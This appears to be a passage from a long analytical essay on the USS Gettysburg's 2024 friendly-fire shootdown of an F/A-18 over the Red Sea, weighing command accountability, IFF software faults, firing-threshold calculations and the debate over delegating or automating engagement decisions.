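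It is less certain how much he knew about the faults in the IFF, which sailors had not properly reported. But he had commanded the ship since February 2023, and that length of service counts against him. After almost two years, whether a crew reports broken equipment and tells the next watch about it depends a good deal on what the captain has insisted on.

The investigators' answer is therefore convincing about the equipment, especially for the first shot, when there was probably time to call Truman. It is less convincing about the team's proficiency. Hodges could have drilled his watch harder, but no drill aboard the cruiser fully replaces practice with the squadrons whose jets the watch has to recognise.

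The fleet-wide flaw doesn't settle the matter. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting, and only Gettysburg is known to have shot down an American jet, which suggests that crews could avoid such a mistake despite the fault. But few of the others are likely to have faced it while the Hawkeye's radar was failing and part of their own radar had just been switched off.

In naval tradition a captain is responsible for everything that happens aboard, but legal liability has a different standard, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Legal 'Near Miss'* points out. It is sensible to consider what Hodges could have found out when deciding whether to trust him with another ship, but convicting him of an offence would require meeting the legal standard. The public accounts of the case mention no court martial.

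### The fleet commander's admission

Vice Admiral Wikoff wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He thought a more accurate assessment would have led people to question more and back each other up better. Air Force Times identifies him as commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa, but he calls himself "the Fleet Commander", presumably meaning of the Fifth Fleet, which he led during the campaign.

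Accumulated risk is easy to underestimate, because the chances that separate safeguards will fail multiply together. Suppose a ship fires at a friendly jet only if four things go wrong: the IFF reply doesn't register, the Link 16 report is missing, the radar loses the jet's history, and nobody speaks up. If the failures are independent, then:

chance that all four fail = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four safeguards failed 5% of the time (an invented rate), all four would fail together about once in 160,000 cases. If each rate rose to 30%, they would all fail about once in 123 cases. Each safeguard would be six times more likely to fail, but the combined risk would be almost 1,300 times higher. An admiral who hears about the four problems separately, over several weeks, is unlikely to guess the size of that increase.

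The real failures were probably not independent. The retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer claimed that IFF replies and Link 16 reports were getting stuck in the same software. If so, those two safeguards would fail together and give little more protection than one. That would leave, in effect, three safeguards, and if each failed independently 30% of the time, all three would fail in about one in 37 cases.

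Wikoff was better placed than Hodges to act on this. He could presumably have pressed for more time together before the strikes, or for another ship to direct air defence until Gettysburg's equipment was working. Four months before the shootdown, he had also let his captains know that he worried more about a failure to fire than about a mistaken shot. That was a defensible priority in a missile campaign, but a commander who encourages captains to shoot takes on more responsibility for checking the systems they use to identify targets.

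### The captain's departure

Hodges left Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, 39 days after the shootdown. He handed command to Captain John Lucas in a ceremony at sea, which is uncommon, but Navy officials told Military.com that the change was on schedule and the circumstances were normal (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident*). The Washington Times describes Hodges's two years in command as a standard tour.

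Air Force Times and The War Zone both write that Hodges was "relieved", which is accurate but easy to misread. In the Navy, an officer who takes over a post relieves the previous holder, so the word can mean either a routine handover or a dismissal.

The Navy removed Truman's captain, Dave Snowden, about a week after the carrier hit a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command repeated that explanation when it released the investigations in December, but did not mention Hodges's departure.

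The evidence therefore suggests that Hodges left at the normal end of his tour, but it does not show that he escaped punishment. The inquiries were still running when he left, and Navy officials could not immediately tell Military.com where he was going next or whether he had received the award that captains traditionally get at the end of a tour.

Hodges kept his command for more than five weeks after his ship fired at two American jets, and no public account mentions any limit on his authority to fire during that time. The contrast with Snowden may have an ordinary explanation. The collision was easier to judge, and investigators concluded that Snowden had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to subordinates. Working out what Gettysburg's watch had seen and heard took much longer. If Hodges's successor was already due in January, removing Hodges early would have put somebody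 else in charge of the cruiser for only a few weeks.

### Whether the Navy should publish the penalties

The Navy removed the names of those it held responsible, and any penalties, from the published report. Even Hodges's name is missing, although he was publicly known to be the captain. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" and that top commanders had reviewed the actions and thought them appropriate. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," the officer added.

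Investigators found that the aircrews were upset by an apparent lack of accountability, and gave this as one reason for the unauthorised accounts of the night. The aircrews had complained before the inquiry was finished, so their complaint was probably about the Navy's immediate response, not the eventual penalties.

Truman's air wing lost three F/A-18s on the deployment, one shot down by Gettysburg and two in accidents aboard the carrier. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who was captain of the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in October 2000, told Task & Purpose that losing none or one was normal. He argued that the public and lawmakers needed to know the root causes of the losses, who had been held responsible, and whether shortfalls in funding for maintenance, training and leadership had contributed.

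His last point is the strongest. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut the strike group's training, and the official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. Congress can provide money to address both problems, which a captain cannot fix. If the public version mainly shows that one officer made a bad decision, lawmakers have less reason to ask about problems like these.

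There is a reasonable argument for withholding the names of junior sailors, since identifying an operator who missed a symbol on a screen would add little to anyone's understanding. The argument is weaker for admirals, and the Navy could list the penalties by position instead. The Navy was more open after the 2020 fire that destroyed the assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard. It named the former captain and executive officer, who each received a punitive letter of reprimand and forfeited pay, according to a CNN report quoted in NIMJ's *US Navy punishes more than 20 sailors over fire that destroyed warship*. A retired vice admiral received a letter of censure.

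Kilby had a better reason for not commenting in January 2025, when investigators were still gathering facts and he did not want to jeopardise their work. Senior officers who comment on a likely outcome can also help the defence if a case goes to trial, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article. By December the Navy had finished its reviews, and the official who replied to reporters gave no new reason for not commenting.

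More people within the Navy may know what happened. Rear Admiral Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so that they could change their practices. If they received a fuller version than the public did, other captains can learn from it.

### Software repairs

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis between the shootdown and December 2025. The jet that was shot down cost roughly $60 million, according to Business Insider. Another officer said sustained combat had exposed software problems that put crews at some risk.

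The IFF problem was among them, and the Navy worked with its contractors on new software. The officer spoke of being "on a path to burn down that technical debt", meaning a backlog of known faults, so the work was evidently unfinished a year after the shootdown.

It is odd that the Navy had not found the flaw earlier, when its analysts ashore were studying the Red Sea engagements so closely. Part of the explanation may be that when an IFF reply goes missing on a quiet night, nobody fires, so the analysts get no recordings. The sailors on watch would see the fault and work around it, but unless they reported it, nobody ashore would learn that other ships had the same one.

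Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who heads the Navy's office for combat systems, said in April 2026 that fighting from the Red Sea to the war with Iran had shortened the time between noticing a weakness and sending a fix to a deployed ship. He credited automated testing and simulated versions of the ships' systems, and his main example was defence against drones (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). By early December 2026 the Navy did not appear to have announced that every ship had the IFF repair.

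Outside confirmation will be hard to get. The Navy expects to finish operational testing of ACB 16, a family of Aegis software versions, in fiscal year 2027. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, will then issue a classified report.

### Training and crews

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface warfare tactics. It has not published a list of them, so outsiders cannot check them against the investigators' findings. Tactics instructors, senior leaders and industry representatives met in January 2026 to review lessons from the fleet and validate new tactics (SMWDC's *WTI Re-Blue 2026* (2026)), but this was the centre's annual meeting and would presumably have happened anyway.

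Some broader changes are public. In *Status of the Force*, a speech to a surface navy conference in January 2026, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane announced that ships would aim to have their fullest crews at the start of basic training and accept more vacancies during maintenance. This should reduce the turnover just before deployment that breaks up practised watch teams. The Navy has few sailors to spare for this. McLane counted 6,559 vacancies on 157 warships, about 42 per ship.

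He also wanted ships to deploy with every sensor and circuit working and with more spare parts. Strictly enforced, that rule might have made someone deal with Gettysburg's IFF before the ship reached the Red Sea, though spare parts would not have fixed a software fault. Neither measure would give a cruiser more time with its carrier, and the Navy's own summary listed lack of time together as the first cause.

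McLane's example of good training came from the destroyer USS The Sullivans on Christmas Eve 2024, two days after the shootdown. At three in the morning, the watch detected a ballistic missile that Yemen's Houthis had launched at Israel, and the tactical action officer called the captain. In the 30 seconds he took to arrive, the watch checked the systems, prepared the weapons and confirmed that it had authority to fire. After a final check, the captain gave the order. The team clearly worked well, but a ballistic missile looks nothing like a returning F/A-18, so the engagement did not test the skill that had failed on Gettysburg.

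The Navy has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from accidents reach future training. The official who described it to Breaking Defense would not promise that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong. In October 2026 the Navy reported its highest count in ten years of the most serious aviation and ship accidents (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). The total covers many kinds of accidents in a year when the fleet was also fighting Iran, so it is very weak evidence of whether crews have become better at recognising their own aircraft.

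## What the campaign's record shows about delegated authority

The US Navy has reported no Houthi hit on any of its warships during the campaign, and it has acknowledged only one ship firing at American aircraft. This record supports letting captains fire without asking permission, but less strongly than it first appears to. Many Houthi missiles would have missed anyway, and the public figures cover the danger to the ships far better than the danger to pilots flying near them.

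### Counting the attacks and the shots

Most of the figures come from senior officers who spoke at conferences in January 2025, so they cover only about the first 15 months of the campaign. Vice Admiral Cooper counted 170 attacks on US warships, and in March the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) put the total at 174. Neither number covers the 52 days of Operation Rough Rider, when the Houthis kept firing. On 28 April 2025 the carrier Truman turned so hard to avoid a ballistic missile that an F/A-18 rolled off the ship, according to Breaking Defense.

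Officials also count different things. Marine Corps Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation that shows more than 200 Houthi attempts against Navy "assets", which may include aircraft. Cooper later told the Senate that the Houthis had fired "hundreds of missiles and UAVs" at US forces by mid-March 2025, Janes reported. He was counting weapons, but in a count of attacks, a raid by 14 drones could be one attack or 14.

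Vice Admiral McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, gave the fullest account of what the ships fired. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s, and 160 five-inch shells. Ships probably fired some of the SM-3s at Iranian missiles heading for Israel in April 2024.

*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that the ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 separate engagements, but 380 is almost certainly the number of rounds, since it is exactly the sum of the two. McLane said that ships fired about two rounds at each incoming missile. At that rate, 220 missiles would account for about 110 targets. Navy ships, aircraft and submarines together engaged more than 400 targets, so aircraft and guns must have engaged many of them.

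Responsible Statecraft estimates that the ships had fired 168 SM-2s, 112 SM-6s and 17 SM-3s by the middle of 2025. The first two figures are McLane's multiplied by 1.4, the ratio of 21 months to 15, so the estimate seems to assume that firing continued at the same average rate. But the rate was uneven. The Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles by February 2024, half the total for SM-2s and SM-6s 11 months later, and the ceasefire began in May 2025.

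Clark (2025), in *How prolonged engagements at sea put the Navy in an unexpected position*, quotes his namesake Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander, who found it "kind of amazing how the Navy has held up with no losses". By February 2024, however, Houthi missiles had twice come within gun range of allied warships, one American and one British, according to The Maritime Executive's *Admiral* (2024).

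| What was counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US warships | 170 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Defense One |
| Attacks on US warships | 174 | To March 2025 | White House |
| Houthi drones that US forces shot down | 480 | To January 2025 | Defense One |
| Drones and missiles that the Navy engaged | More than 400 | To January 2025 | TWZ |
| Surface-to-air missiles that US ships fired | 220 | To January 2025 | TWZ |
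| US warships lost | None | To early 2025 | Clark |
| US aircraft that US warships fired at | 2, of which 1 lost | December 2024 | Marine Corps Times |

Allied ships fired at three friendly aircraft in two incidents, including the German frigate Hessen's shots at a US drone. There is no good public count of the cruise and ballistic missiles that ships shot down.

### Why the rate of friendly fire is unknown

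Gettysburg fired two of the Navy's 220 missiles at friendly jets, or just under 1%. One jet was lost against 480 drones, a ratio of about 0.2%. Neither percentage is a good measure of the risk to a pilot. If the Houthis had launched twice as many drones and the ships had shot them all down, the second figure would have halved without making pilots any safer on the flight back.

A pilot needs to know how often a ship fires at a friendly aircraft within range. The Navy doesn't publish the number of such flights, and the rate depends heavily on which flights are counted. If carrier aircraft made 50 flights a day for 300 days (both invented figures), ships fired at two in 15,000, or one in 7,500. But if only 300 of those flights passed a ship that was under attack and had a failing IFF, the rate for those flights was one in 150.

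The two jet incidents also happened on the same night and had the same cause, so they count as one event, which is very little evidence. If campaigns like this one produced one such night on average, 37% of them would produce none, and their navies would probably credit their procedures for a result that was due to chance.

Near misses would be a better guide, but the public hears about few of them. Even Gettysburg's second shot became public only through pilots' leaked messages. A crew that labels a jet hostile and corrects the mistake ten seconds later has no reason to tell a journalist. Military Times' *All the Houthi-US Navy incidents in the Middle East* (2024), probably the most convenient list of engagements, relies on CENTCOM announcements and press reporting, so it leaves out incidents that were never made public. The American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy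 cruiser launched a missile* (2025) called the shootdown the first friendly fire incident in decades, but it may only be the first that became public.

A logbook kept on Gettysburg gives an idea of what such lists miss. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, draws on the redacted investigation. It wrongly places the shootdown in Operation Rough Rider, but it gives details that most press accounts lack. It reports that the logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown, or about 77 in total. The public knows of one night on which such failures contributed to a shot.

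### How sure a captain has to be

A captain who waits for certainty will sometimes wait too long, so the useful question is how likely a contact has to be hostile before firing is the better choice. Call that chance p. Let F be the expected loss from hitting a friend and H the expected loss from letting a missile through. Firing is better when the loss it prevents is greater than the loss it risks:

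p × H > (1 − p) × F

Rearranged, this gives the firing threshold:

p > F / (F + H)

If F is two deaths, the crew of an F/A-18F, and H is 30 deaths, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6%. These inputs are invented, but 30 deaths is plausible, since the Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors.

A threshold of 6% is surprisingly low. If nine of ten approaching contacts were friendly jets, firing at all ten would kill 18 people and holding fire would kill 30. On those numbers a captain should shoot, even though most of the aircraft hit would be friendly.

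If later defences stop four out of five of the missiles that the first interceptor would have been fired at, H falls from 30 to 6 and the threshold rises to 25%. H is closer to 30 for a lone destroyer with a failing gun, but it was probably closer to 6 for Gettysburg, which had its own close defences and other ships nearby.

The threshold also depends on what else the contact might be. If it could be either a missile or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the number on the flight USS Vincennes shot down, the threshold is 91%.

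The formula leaves out the cost of the jet and the effect on pilots who no longer trust their escorts, both of which would raise the threshold. It also leaves out the chance that the crew survives, as both men did when they ejected before Gettysburg's missile could kill them, and including that chance would lower the threshold.

During an attack, crews follow rules with a built-in threshold rather than calculating any of this. Kevin Eyer, the retired cruiser captain, wrote in Station HYPO that during an "Air Warning Red", when the group is under attack, the defending ships must kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule is sensible if nearly every friendly aircraft has a label. In the earlier example of one missile and ten jets, if 30% of the jets lose their labels, an unlabelled contact is hostile only 25% of the time, which is right at the higher threshold.

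Height and speed could then show whether the contact was a jet or a missile. According to Shukla, the first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots. A C-802 missile flies below 100 feet at nearly twice that speed. The display may have shown something different, and the Houthis had other missiles, but if those readings reached the captain, they should have made him think a missile was much less likely.

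### Whether delegation failed, or the things it depends on

According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, the Navy attributed the shootdown to problems with training and teamwork and did not fault the delegation of authority. On this view, the captain was the right person to hold the authority, but he did not get the support he needed from his people and equipment.

Eyer puts more of the blame on the Navy ashore. He wrote that the Navy rushed out Gettysburg's software with significant faults and did not tell the crew about them. He also claimed that the ship's training results would have counted as a failure in the 2000s, but that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it has too few cruisers and carriers to hold one back. He does not name his informants, and the second claim is especially hard to check, though it fits the investigators' finding that the watch was not proficient enough.

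Shukla accepts most of these facts but argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the battle clearly. He thinks the strike group needed tighter procedural control because its IFF and data links had known faults, and that only a central authority could judge how much freedom each ship should have.

He also objects to how the group split its air defence. An air warfare commander on Truman controlled the defending fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the missiles. The two had to coordinate constantly, yet Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, with nothing on where fighters would hand targets over to ships.

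Shukla is right that the amount of delegated authority should depend on the condition of the equipment. It makes little sense to give a captain whose IFF fails 11 times a day the same freedom as one whose IFF works. But central control would have needed a well-informed central command, and Gettysburg had not reported the five IFF failures it had in the five hours before the shot, although the strike group's standing orders required every US ship to have a fully working system.

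The staff was also slow. By Shukla's account, Gettysburg radioed at 23:24 Zulu that it was engaging the track with missiles. A superior was expected to object at that point if he disagreed, but the admiral's battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes. If the ship had needed his consent to fire, the jet would have been safe, but a sea-skimming cruise missile would have reached the ship in about 90 seconds.

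A narrower restriction would have been safer. The admiral could have left Gettysburg free to fire at ballistic missiles but required its captain to call Truman before firing at anything that might be an aircraft on approach. The captain would have kept the decision when speed mattered most, and the staff would not have had to work faster.

The absence of hits on US ships is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. The British, French and Germans also let their ships decide, so there is no fleet that asked permission each time to compare them with. Missile flight times are better evidence, because they were too short for a headquarters ashore to answer before a missile arrived.

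### Whether machines should decide more

A captain who has 15 seconds to decide and relies on a computer for the track, the identity and the choice of weapon may do little more than approve the computer's recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, a US AI policy group, argues that short decision times and people's tendency to trust automation turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines the same problem through older disasters, including Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

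ARI concludes from that argument that governments should secure human control soon, because this becomes harder with each new autonomous system they buy. Someone else could accept the same argument and conclude that the person should be removed from the decision.

The best case for automating engagement decisions comes from just after the campaign. In June 2025 attack drones closed in on the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner while it was defending Israel. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) reports that the ship's combat management system "decided" to engage the last drone with the five-inch gun, which hit it with the third shot at a few hundred feet. It is unclear whether "decided" is meant literally. The system may have proposed the gun and left an officer to consent, but at that distance the officer would have had no time to consider alternatives.

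Gettysburg's crew had time to assess the two tracks but misjudged them, so a faster decision would not have helped the pilots. Shukla's timeline puts one to two minutes between the first detection of the tracks and the first launch, with three people involved: the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer running air defence.

An automatic system would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have received the same unlabelled tracks. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a wrong classification inside an AI system could spread across a network before anyone can stop it. In automatic mode, the shout that saved the third jet might have come too late.

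Software does have advantages that mattered that night. It does not get tired after nine hours on watch or forget that a contact is at 2,000 feet. It can also block a shot, as with the automatic IFF check before launch that Eyer described. Giving software more power to block shots is much less risky for pilots than giving it more power to fire, although a faulty block could leave a ship defenceless.

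A sponsored post on Breaking Defense (2025) describes a contractor's work with the Navy to add AI to Aegis. The system would instantly assess a threat and rank the ways to engage it by probability of success, with a human still in the loop. The contractor has an interest in promoting the idea. Such a ranking would not have helped Gettysburg, whose first missile hit the target its crew had chosen. A warning that the IFF had failed five times since the early evening would have been more useful.

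Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College was wary of relying on tightly coupled networks at all, telling Defense One, "There's gonna be a problem."

The tempo argument is strongest for the last few seconds before impact, and ships have had automatic guns to defend them in those seconds for decades. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that international debates on autonomous weapons often overlook such existing systems. The Red Sea campaign could have supplied good evidence about them, but outsiders don't know how USS Gravely's crew had set the ship's Phalanx, so they can't tell whether the gun fired the closest shot of the campaign automatically or on a person's command.

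### What firmer checks would cost

Many specialists want people to do more before a weapon fires. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes two researchers at Britain's defence laboratory, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who call for systems that require human input at specific steps in targeting. It also quotes the chair of a UN expert group, who wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed".

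Hardly anyone would object to "context-appropriate", and it doesn't tell a captain what to do. The firing threshold can make it more precise. Let c be the share of friendly aircraft that a check would save, and d the extra chance that a missile gets through because the crew paused to check. Firing at once beats checking first only when:

p > c × F / (c × F + d × H)

Suppose a call to the carrier would identify nine friendly jets out of ten, and the delay raises a missile's chance of getting through by ten percentage points. With F at 2 as before, the thresholds are:

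| Expected deaths if a missile gets through (H) | Fire rather than hold fire | Fire at once rather than check first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 6% | Above 38% |
| 6 | Above 25% | Above 75% |

When the likelihood that a contact is hostile falls between the two percentages in a row, the captain should call to ask whether anyone claims it, and fire if nobody does. If the ship has other defences to fall back on, this applies to contacts that are 25% to 75% likely to be hostile, which is most of the doubtful ones. If time is so short that calling would raise the missile's chance of hitting the ship by 50 percentage points, the 38% in the first row drops to 11%, and the captain should seldom wait.

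This is a reason to require crews to check contacts that could be aircraft, but not ballistic missiles, which are close to 100% likely to be hostile anyway. Under such a rule, Gettysburg's crew would have had to check before firing the first shot. They could have waited at least 20 seconds and still had time to fire two interceptors.

A second check is useful only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. Another IFF challenge from Gettysburg might have failed like the last one, while a voice call to Truman used different equipment and people. The people asked also have to know the answer, and the allies that Hessen's crew contacted did not.

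Checks also have drawbacks between attacks. Shukla reports that the shootdown led to a sharp reduction in flying and to more restrictive air defence procedures. Fewer flights leave fewer friendly jets at risk, but also fewer fighters to shoot down drones far from the ships. The crews that a limit on flying was meant to relieve could therefore face more drones. Shukla gives no figures, so the size and duration of this effect are unclear.

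### The fighting of 2026

US warships have again spent a long period under fire, this time in the war with Iran, and two deployments of one destroyer allow a rough comparison. USS Spruance shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones on its 2024 deployment, according to McLane. It destroyed 12 drones and four cruise missiles on the deployment that ended in November 2026, Bahtic reported. The totals, 13 and 16, are similar, but the second deployment lasted 12 months and included a blockade and strikes on Iran, so the totals are weak evidence of how often the crew had to make a quick decision.

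Other reports have even less detail. The Associated Press' *US military says it shot down Iranian missiles, drones* (2026) reports that in June 2026 US forces shot down four Iranian drones launched towards the Strait of Hormuz, but it gives no new information about who approved the intercepts.

Even the record of hits is now in dispute. In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have badly damaged the destroyers Delbert D. Black and John Paul Jones with ballistic missiles. CENTCOM replied that a US warship had evaded the attacks and nobody was hurt (Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026)). Iran's claim is doubtful because it gave no details of the damage. CENTCOM's word "evaded" could mean either that the crew shot the missiles down or that the missiles missed.

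The worst friendly fire incident of the war destroyed three F-15Es on 1 March and did not involve a ship. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a missile battery. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) later cited reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. If so, a pilot made the same mistake three times in a row, much as Gettysburg's crew nearly did. Another aircraft also shot down the US F-16 lost near Hormuz on 4 December.

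The Navy has announced no case in 2026 of a warship firing at a friendly aircraft. It has not published how many friendly flights passed its ships, so the lack of known cases could mean that the repairs and retraining worked, or that no jet returned past a ship that had a failing IFF system and was under attack.
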